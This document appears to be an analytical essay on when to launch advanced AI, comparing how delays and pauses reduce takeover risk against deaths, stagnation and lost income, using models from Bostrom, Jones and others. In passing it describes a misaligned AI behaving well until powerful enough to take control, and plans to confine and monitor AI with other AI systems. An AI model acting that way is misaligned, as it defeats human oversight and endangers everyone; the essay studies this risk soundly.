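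The same person guesses that the slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third or a half. If a hundredfold increase in safety work only halves the risk, each doubling lowers it by about 10%, so the guess already includes steeply diminishing returns. Some of that reduction doesn't require delay. A company could raise its safety effort from 7% to 70% and still launch on the original date. At the same rate of return, that alone would remove about 29% of the risk.

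AIs could do far more research in a year than humans could. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could finish in a few years. People would first have to align those AIs well enough to trust their results, though, and that work might not go any faster.

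### Three ways the risk could fall

McAleese assumed that the failure probability would fall in a straight line, from 50% to zero over 50 years. He expected researchers to solve the easiest problems first, which would slow later progress. But he also expected the number of researchers to grow and the systems they studied to resemble the first superintelligence more closely over time, which he thought would make up for the slowdown.

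One reader objected that it would be very surprising if reducing the risk from 50% to 49% took as long as reducing it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese conceded that he might have underestimated diminishing returns. He had offered little support for a linear decline beyond his guess that the different effects would cancel out.

Exponential growth is possible for a while, however. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives 10% to 25% a year as the historical growth rate of the effective altruism community, and argues that money, researchers and knowledge can all compound if advanced AI arrives later. Suppose each unit of work removes the same share of the remaining risk, and the first year's work removes 2% of it. If the amount of work grows by 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to about 15% in 20 years, compared with 30% on McAleese's line.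 This estimate is probably too optimistic, because new researchers may duplicate each other's work, but it means the straight line could be wrong in either direction.

The straight line also has the odd implication that people should wait the full 50 years, until no risk is left, if the stagnation hazard is below 1% a year. A fall in risk of one percentage point a year then always exceeds the break-even reduction.

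Binder's model and the simpler versions of Bostrom's assume that risk falls by a constant proportion each year, so each year of delay removes less risk than the one before. The weakness of this assumption is that the rate stays the same whether or not researchers have an advanced AI to study.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets the rate at which risk falls depend on what safety researchers have to work with. Before advanced AI exists, they have to study earlier systems and hope that their methods will carry over, and the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once developers have built a system they could deploy, researchers can examine it directly, run it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his illustrative figures, the risk falls at 70% a year for about three and a half months and at 25% a year for the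 following year, removing 48% of it in total. After these easier gains run out, the rate drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

The table shows how many percentage points each year of waiting removes from a 50% risk. In the last column, the wait begins when developers have a deployable system, and the five-year period uses a rate of 5% a year.

| Year of waiting | McAleese's straight line | Constant 5% a year | Bostrom's phases |
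|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| 2nd | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 3rd | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 8th | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 20th | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

After 20 years, the risk is 18% with constant decline and 15% with Bostrom's phases. But with the phases, more than 60% of the improvement comes in the first year. If people could agree to only one year of delay, they should save it until a deployable system exists. Launching after that year would carry a risk of 28.5%, compared with 47.5% if they used the year beforehand and launched as soon as the system was ready.

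The advantage of delaying late rather than early shrinks as the late pause gets longer. Adding a second year to the late pause would lower the risk from 28.5% to 25.2%, while adding a year before the system exists would lower it to 27.1%. Once the late pause exceeds about six years, another year of early delay would lower the risk more than another year of late pause.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He favors a brief pause because he counts ordinary deaths among people alive today, which make waiting much more harmful. If only existential risk counted and the stagnation hazard were the middle value of 0.03% a year, a delay that removed just 2% of the remaining AI risk each year would be worthwhile until that risk fell to about 1.5%.

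All of Bostrom's rates are assumptions. He acknowledges that the world could become more dangerous just when research is fastest, for example if nearly finished systems helped people make new bioweapons or raised the stakes enough to start a war.

### The estimates as yearly rates

To compare estimates that cover different periods, one can convert each to a rate of safety progress:

*λ* = ln(risk before / risk after) / years

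A commenter in an online debate about pausing AI guessed that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. If halving the risk takes the full five years, *λ* is ln 2 / 5, or about 14% a year. Because this rate is continuous, the risk falls by slightly less after one year, 13%. The difference is larger at higher rates, so a rate of 63% a year reduces the risk by only 47% after one year.

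| Estimate | Change in risk | Rate of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, first year | 50% to 49% | 2% |
| Bostrom, before advanced AI exists | 5% to 10% lower each year | 5% to 11% |
| Commenter, five-year slowdown | Half as high | 14% |
| Advocate of a two-year slowdown | A third to a half lower | 20% to 35% |
| Bostrom, first year with a deployable system | 43% lower | 56% |
| Gan, 12-month pause | 75% to 40% | 63% |

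The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. The highest rates are for a single year when AI can already do AI research or is ready to deploy, and the lowest are for ordinary years of research before then. The high rates shouldn't be extended over a decade, since ten years at 63% would cut a 75% risk to about 0.1%, a far larger reduction than anyone in the table predicts.

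Some estimates of risk reduction don't include a time period. One forum participant guessed that a huge amount of conventional machine-learning research, done very well at the right moment, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Converting this guess to a yearly rate would require knowing how long the research would take.

Several of the higher figures come from people who want a slowdown, which is a reason to discount them. But even a low rate of risk reduction can be enough to justify delay. With a 20% probability of failure and the high estimate of the stagnation hazard, 0.2% a year, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of failure by 0.16 percentage points, or 0.8% of the risk.

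### Plans with more time and more support

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with progressively less political support for safety. In the best one, strong international cooperation gives developers about ten years for safety work, and the risk of an AI takeover is 7%. In the second, the US government secures one to three years. In the third, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In the fourth, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In the worst, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and the risk is 75%.

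Dividing the difference between the best and worst cases over ten years would give a rate of 24% a year, but that rate would include the effects of everything else that differs between them. International cooperation brings more researchers, more computing power and less pressure to race, as well as a longer delay. The case with a small safety team differs from the worst case mainly in effort. Governments that agree to a ten-year slowdown would probably also handle other parts of the transition better. To isolate the effect of time, Greenblatt would have to estimate how one extra year changes the risk when the people, resources and level of cooperation stay the same.

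Greenblatt advises concentrating on situations in which a company has a few months' lead or only a small team is trying. In those situations, much of the improvement would have to come from using limited time better.

The same problem affects figures for the ten-year slowdown proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the American and Chinese governments carry out the plan. He also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If that is treated as a 50% risk, a fall to 15% over ten years would imply safety progress of about 12% a year. However, the two estimates concern different events, and the plan involves far more than waiting.

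Plan A uses the idea that late research is more valuable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), developers would pause in the mid-2030s, once AI reached the level of top human experts, and put those systems to work on alignment. They would keep the AI in guarded data centres and have other AI systems watch it, because they could not yet be sure of its goals. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

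### Learning by using AI

Barnett puts the chance that AI will directly cause human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and is very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully lower it. He thinks technologies become safe through use, as developers see what goes wrong in the real world and fix it, so stopping development would interrupt the process that produces useful safety research.

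Correcting AI systems after release works for failures that people can see and survive. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users complain and the developer can change it. A misaligned AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control gives no such warning, and people might not get a chance to correct it.

Tests can also overstate progress on the failures that people do see, because a fix that works in the laboratory may not work elsewhere. Suppose a year of research halves the failures that developers measure, but only a fifth of that improvement applies at the launch of advanced AI. The failure probability would then fall by 10% rather than 50%.

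Fast development can also interrupt the feedback that Barnett wants to protect. Some people who favour a slowdown think AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year, and perhaps in less than four months. Developers would then have little time to learn from one system before building the next. A slowdown limited to new capabilities would give them more time, while businesses, doctors and scientists kept finding new uses for existing AI.

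Even if Barnett is right that a pause would have little effect, it might still lower existential risk overall. If the failure probability is 4% and the stagnation hazard is 0.03% a year, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the failure probability by about 0.03 percentage points, or 0.7% of the risk. At the high hazard of 0.2% a year, it would have to remove about 5% of the risk, and Barnett's scepticism would be a serious objection. His case against delay also rests on the harm to people alive today, which this comparison doesn't include.

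### How a delay can backfire

A delay could also raise the probability of failure. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, apart from the danger that the pause becomes permanent. Development might move to less cautious countries or continue in secret. If a government exempted national security work, more development might move into the military, with less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety research. Calls for a pause could also convince governments that AI is strategically important and intensify the race.

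If a pause came too early and seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse to pause again later. With Bostrom's phases, that could mean giving up a later year of delay that removes 21.5 points of risk for an earlier one that removes 2.5.

A pause can create a different problem if chip production and research into training methods continue, because developers can build much more powerful systems as soon as the pause ends. AI then advances in a sudden jump, and people get less experience with the systems in between. Kokotajlo estimates that developers who resumed racing after a deal collapsed might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before the deal. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team.

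Cheaper hardware also makes cheating easier to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the other 1.5%. If dangerous systems eventually needed only a university laboratory's computers, inspectors could no longer enforce a deal. Astral Codex Ten therefore recommends using the time gained from an agreement within a decade or two. Arms-control treaties have a mixed record. The main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades in total, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

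The break-even rule can include the risk of collapse. Suppose a deal has a chance *c* of collapsing each year, and that a collapse leads to a rushed launch with failure probability *p*ᶜ. A year of waiting then has an additional expected cost of *c*(*p*ᶜ − *p*), and it pays when:

*λp* > *s*(1 − *p*) + *c*(*p*ᶜ − *p*)

The threshold risk becomes:

*p*\* = (*s* + *c* × *p*ᶜ) / (*s* + *λ* + *c*)

The table assumes a stagnation hazard of 0.03% a year, an initial failure probability of 20%, and safety progress of 5% a year. The 1% yearly chance of collapse is illustrative, though one participant in the debate over delay gave the same figure for the chance of a shock that would disrupt a government-led slowdown.

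| If the deal collapses | Threshold risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of collapse | 0.6% | 70 years |
| 1% chance a year, returning the risk to 20% | 3.8% | 33 years |
| 1% chance a year, raising the risk to 50% | 8.8% | 16 years |

Kokotajlo proposes that if the deal breaks down, countries destroy any data centres built after it, so that a new race would start with no more computing power than the old one. If this kept the risk after a collapse at 20% instead of 50%, the best delay would be about twice as long. Without this safeguard, the chance of collapse initially adds 0.3 points of risk per year of delay, about 12 times as much as the stagnation hazard does.

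## Counting the cost of waiting in the lives of people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the eight billion people alive. The stagnation hazard doesn't include these deaths, because civilisation survives them. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, these deaths are most of what is lost by waiting. Bostrom takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and many of the optimal launch dates he calculates are only a few years away, whereas the earlier examples allowed decades of delay.

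### Launching now or never

Bostrom estimates that without advanced AI, the average person would live another 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With advanced AI, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. In a commentary on Bostrom's paper, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström agrees that an aligned superintelligence would offer excellent prospects for radical life extension.

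If launching AI now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. Launching now is better than never launching when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation behind these limits leaves out the option of launching later, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch now. Suppose the risk is 95% and safety work lowers it by 10% a year. Launching now gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 without launching. But after fifteen and a half years the risk has fallen below 19%, and waiting until then to launch gives about 787. When a reader described the 97% risk as acceptable under the model, Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading. He meant only that launching raises life expectancy at any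 risk up to that level.

### Eight months or 29 years

To find the best date, Bostrom puts a person's yearly chance of death into the threshold formula with a residual hazard. That chance is 1/40, or 2.5%, before AI and 1/1,400 afterwards. If the failure probability starts at 20% and falls by 10% each year, the continuous rate of safety progress is −ln 0.9, or about 10.5%. The threshold is:

*p*\* = (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.1054) = 18.6%

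The risk falls to that level in about eight months.

For the survival of civilisation, with a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year and no residual hazard, the same formula gives a risk of 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1054), or 0.94%. The risk takes about 29 years to fall to that level.

The AI is equally dangerous in both cases and safety research is equally productive, so the difference comes from the yearly danger of waiting, which is 25 times as high for a person as for civilisation. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of AI risk. To break even, it has to remove 1.9 points for a person, on Bostrom's figures, but only 0.08 points for civilisation.

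The table shows how a wait chosen for one purpose affects the other.

| Wait before launch | Average person's remaining years | Civilisation's chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 | 80.0% |
| 8 months | 1,121 | 81.3% |
| 5 years | 1,094 | 87.8% |
| 10 years | 1,023 | 92.1% |
| 29 years | 692 | 96.2% |

The two aims conflict less over the first few years than the gap between eight months and 29 years suggests. Waiting five years instead of eight months reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 2% and raises civilisation's chances by more than six percentage points. Waiting the full 29 years reduces life expectancy by more than a third.

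The choice of 1,400 years has little effect on the best time to launch. One reader complained that the figure was arbitrary, and that a million would have made immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily. But even if successful AI made people immortal, the threshold would rise only to 19.2%, and the best wait would still be about five months. Slower cures would also matter little. If they arrived ten years after launch, the best wait would be about nine months.

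Whether AI can stop ageing at all matters much more. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 6.4% and the best delay would be almost 11 years.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. With a 50% initial risk, the best delay is 9.4 years if risk falls by 10% a year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year. If it falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, since they would gain too little safety before they died. For a 95% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, Bostrom's paper wrongly lists a delay of 14.3 years, which is the correct value for an 80% risk. A reader who rebuilt the model got about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same value. The mistake doesn't affect the other results.

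### How many people die each year

A more serious problem is that Bostrom's 2.5% is more than three times the share of people who die each year. He assumes that everyone's chance of death stays constant until AI arrives, and a constant 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of their risk of dying is several decades away. At 2.5%, a one-year delay would result in about 200 million deaths, whereas 62 million people now die each year.

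If the death rate changes over time, the risk at which people should stop waiting depends on the death rate at that moment. Using the actual annual death rate of 0.78% in the formula lowers this threshold from 18.6% to 6.2% and raises the best delay from eight months to 11 years. But the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, which shortens the best delay to about ten years.

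With this correction, even someone who cares only about people alive today and accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions in this example should want to wait about a decade.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it. Every row uses his constant 2.5% death rate and assumes that safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year.

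| Assumption added | Best delay, 20% initial risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after AI | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years of life favors a longer wait because it reduces what people gain from AI. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. AI then less than doubles the value of a person's future, rather than multiplying it by 35 as it would without discounting.

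Better lives after AI make people more eager to launch, but this effect is limited too. Even if later years are ten times as good as present ones, the best delay at a 50% initial risk is still 4.1 years with the same discount rate. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting shortens the best delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

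Risk aversion matters because few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this by valuing each extra year slightly less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. On his scale, doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by about 1.67. A person with these preferences would still take a large risk, accepting a 39% chance of immediate death for a 61% chance of doubling their remaining years. People who would refuse that gamble should wait longer than the last row suggests.

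### Priority for people who are worse off

The average also hides a conflict between old and young. If safety work lowers the probability of failure by 10% a year, a person with a 10% chance of dying this year gains from an immediate launch whenever that probability is below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after AI, so launching this year wouldn't make them safer, though they might still want the better life.

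Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch. Sick, old and poor people have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them won't live until the odds improve. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He doesn't calculate how much the extra weight would shorten the wait.

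The result depends on who counts as worse off. Some people think that about 70 years is a full life and that later years add little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which successful AI could relieve. Even now, many old people value extra years highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

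His reply is persuasive about the value of a long life, but it doesn't settle who should get priority. He ranks people by how their lives would go without AI. If we instead rank them by how their lives turn out, a ten-year-old killed in a failed launch is worse off than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay, which could favour waiting.

### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach a deployable system quickly and then pause. In his model, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In some cases, speeding up the stage before the pause is worthwhile because the most productive period of safety work then starts sooner.

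The best length for the pause depends on the death rate. At Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, the pause should last about 1.3 years and end when the fast progress does. At the actual death rate, it should continue for another five years of slower progress, for a total of about 6.3 years. Both figures assume the phases described earlier and a 50% risk when the system first exists, and they leave out discounting and the other refinements. Using the actual death rate therefore weakens the case for a brief pause much more than the case for pausing late.

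Bostrom finds that the best pause would be somewhat shorter if the death rate doubled once a deployable system existed. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Medical progress without advanced AI

Bostrom does consider other medical progress, though several readers objected that he treats superintelligence as almost the only route to much longer lives. He thinks it might make sense to launch AI 50 years from now if people became confident that treatments would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could expect to survive the wait, since their risk of death over those 50 years would be no greater than over ten years at present. They could reasonably favour a later launch as soon as they foresaw the treatments, even before anyone received them.

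One reader replied that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity research is, although he admits that it could greatly change the best date for launching AI. Bostrom answered that longevity research has made slow progress. Nearly finished AI systems might speed it up, but new treatments would still need clinical trials and time to reach most of the world.

The missing estimate matters because a medical improvement far short of curing ageing would change the result. If medicine halved Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, the threshold would fall to 10% and the best delay would rise from eight months to about six and a half years.

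Other readers suggested preserving people's brains after death so that advanced AI might revive them later. If this worked reliably for half of those who died, it would reduce the number of lives lost by waiting about as much as halving the death rate would. Bostrom thinks existing methods have a reasonable chance of preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

### How much risk people would accept

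Commenters on *Winning the power to lose*, an essay in the debate over pausing AI, proposed accepting an additional 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.002% of existential risk to avoid a year's delay. Someone who is indifferent between the delay and the added risk treats extinction as equivalent to that year's 62 million deaths divided by the added risk. This assumes that launching a year earlier would prevent all of those deaths, and it ignores the chance that the launch fails anyway.

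| Risk accepted to avoid a year's delay | Expected deaths among people alive today | Extinction counts the same as |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 6.2 billion deaths |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 62 billion deaths |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 620 billion deaths |
| 0.002% | 160,000 | 3.1 trillion deaths |

The 1% figure is close to what someone would choose if they counted only present lives. A figure of 0.1% would make extinction about eight times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, so most of the loss would have to come from something else, such as the lives of future people. A figure of 0.002% would make it almost 400 times as bad. Someone might also choose a low figure because they doubt that advanced AI would save most of the people who die in a given year.

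The break-even risk reductions are lower if we allow for the chance that the launch fails. With a 20% chance of failure and the actual death rate, Bostrom's model gives a break-even reduction of about 0.55 percentage points.

Barnett, who wants to weigh AI risk against the benefits to people alive today, would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. His break-even reduction therefore lies somewhere between 0.1 and 10 points a year. Both answers make sense for someone who counts only present lives, because nearly 8% of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes over a decade, a large loss for a one-point reduction in risk. Someone who gave future generations even a modest weight might accept both delays.

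### People who do not exist yet

The most common objection to Bostrom's approach is that it ignores future generations. One commenter compared it to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. By the same reasoning, the commenter added, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He pointed out that governments do far more for current citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now. The commenter accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. Another participant doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future,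 citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

Even a modest concern for future generations favors a much later launch if waiting improves safety. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect 1,008 years of life. The delay became at least four years in every case Bostrom considered. People willing to give up half of their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years. The reader noted that the sacrifice is pointless if safety never improves.

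The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the model also leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for family might roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world. The reply about family is reasonable, but the wish for humanity to continue has no equivalent that favors less delay. Bostrom said that this wish belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

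Some people may not want very long lives. One reader asked how the trade-off would change if life extension had no value, but nobody in the discussion worked it out. If AI left lifespans unchanged but made life twice as good, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 9.6%, and the best delay in the standard example is seven years. If AI improved neither the length nor the quality of life, people would have no personal reason to accept any risk.

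The benefits might also reach only some people. If a random tenth of humanity got the longer lives and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97% to 77%, and the best delay in the example would be almost three years. Those who knew they would be left out would have no reason to accept the risk.

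Death may not be the worst outcome, either. One commenter feared that a few powerful people would control AI and keep everyone else in servitude forever. If half of all failures led to lives as bad as the lives after a success would be good, the threshold would fall from 18.6% to 12.4%, and the wait would grow from eight months to four and a half years.

If the best delay under the model is three years today, only two years of waiting would remain a year from now, because the failure probability would have fallen while the threshold stayed the same. One reader objected that the wait would never end, since the people alive in a year would again have 40 years left on average and the best delay would seem to be another three years. The delay would keep being extended only if people expected safety to improve each year and it never did. They would then have to lower their estimate of safety progress,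 which raises the threshold and can make it best to launch at once.

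## Counting the cost of waiting in lost income and future lives

Delaying advanced AI also costs money, because people get its economic benefits later. Economists convert this loss into an equivalent risk of death so that they can compare it with a change in the probability of failure.

### Converting income into risk

The conversion uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025) reports in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that US agencies use about that figure or more when they set safety rules. The figure applies only to small risks, since most people would give everything they had to escape certain death.

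Suppose a year's delay costs everyone 3% of their income for that year. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, gives US output per person as around $86,000, so each person loses about $2,600. Dividing that loss by $10 million gives a mortality risk of about 0.026%. The loss happens only if the launch would have gone well, so with a 20% failure probability the break-even reduction is about 0.021 percentage points, close to the 0.024 points for the middle value of the stagnation hazard.

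The loss could also recur every year. If advanced AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 5%, launching a year late leaves people about 3% poorer in every later year than they would otherwise have been. Losing $2,600 a year for 30 years adds up to about $77,000, equivalent to a mortality risk of about 0.8%. Discounting future losses by 3% a year lowers the equivalent risk to about 0.5%.

This calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable however rich people become. At 5% growth, incomes would more than quadruple in 30 years, and people would then miss the last 3% of their income much less than they would today.

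### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) models an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. People choose how long to run it before switching it off for good. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, running the AI for another year costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 0.06. It gains 0.10, so people should continue. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop when:

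value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

Here the right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10. People have to become richer before the left-hand side rises from 6 to 10, and how much richer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

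| Risk aversion (γ) | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, and people should never switch the AI on for any value of γ in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

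The results differ so much because wellbeing has no upper limit when γ is 1 but approaches a ceiling when γ is above 1. With Jones's figures and a γ of 2, unlimited consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better than a year at today's American average. Poorer people are further below the ceiling and have more to gain, so Jones expects them to accept larger gambles than rich people would.

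### When AI also saves lives

In a second model, Jones assumes that launching AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
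| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, but halving the death rate would on its own justify a risk of up to 25%. Longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In Jones's model, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable.

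A lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight, can lower or raise the tolerable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no fall in mortality, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. But the rise to 91% depends on comparing launching now with never launching. If people waited 50 years for a safer AI, nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives.

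Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further. We can also use his second model to calculate the risk reduction at which a year's delay breaks even, by comparing a launch now with a launch after one more ordinary year.

| Assumptions | Failure probability 5% | Failure probability 20% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.64 points | 0.36 points |
| γ = 2 | 0.10 points | None |
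| γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate | 0.55 points | 0.26 points |

"None" means that waiting is better even if AI gets no safer. At a 20% risk of extinction, a person who gains little from extra wealth would rather live an ordinary year before taking that risk. Most of the other values are above the 0.16-point reduction in risk needed to offset the high stagnation hazard, so income and health can easily matter more to people alive today than the background risk does.

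### Pausing to make AI safer

In Jones's first model, consumption stops growing once people switch the AI off. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by letting consumption keep growing by 2% a year after that. With γ close to 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, this shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Running the AI therefore looks much better to someone who expects stagnation without it than to someone who expects ordinary growth.

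Houlden also models a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming the AI would bring 30% growth. The pause helped only if the value of extra consumption declined slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. When it hurt, it lowered that value by about 0.4% or less.

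He then let people choose the length of the pause. When yearly risk fell by about 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause was five years in one case and 13 in another with a lower discount rate. In most cases he found no pause worthwhile. But in August 2025 he reported that his code had missed some of the best solutions, and that pausing was worthwhile in more cases with the corrected version.

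A pause may also cost less income than its length suggests. Gan points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, developers reach later milestones faster once they resume, so a six-month pause delays the later benefits by less than six months. But catching up this way also produces the sudden jump that can make a pause backfire.

### Spending money instead of time

People can also pay to make AI safer without delaying it. In his 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on reducing its risks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the danger would arrive within the next two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could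 be justified, provided the spending worked.

In Jones's main example, the extinction risk is 1%, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other quantities. In 65% of them, the optimal amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year, and the optimal amount averaged 8.1%. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson.

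In another 33% of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the main example, it would not be worth starting. Jones has no measurements of how much risk a dollar removes, so he drew the effectiveness of spending at random from a wide range. The 65% therefore depends on his assumptions and is not the probability that such spending would be worthwhile.

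A pause in AI development that costs 3% of a year's income is one way of spending 3% of GDP on safety. It is a poor way if spending the same amount on research or better security would reduce risk more.

### Why some economists accept almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. They compare 1.75% annual growth without an AI takeover to 30% annual growth under AI systems that make all the major decisions. With a 3% discount rate, they calculate that the faster growth would be worth an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5, a value they consider realistic.

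Much of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's results and Jones's comes from how they value life. Jones chooses his figures so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at subsistence has no value, and their results are consistent with people now consuming about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If γ is above 1, people that far above subsistence are already close to the ceiling on wellbeing, so faster growth adds almost nothing to it.

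The table shows what their assumptions imply about the value of life, and how their tolerable risks would change if they used Jones's value.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Tolerable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
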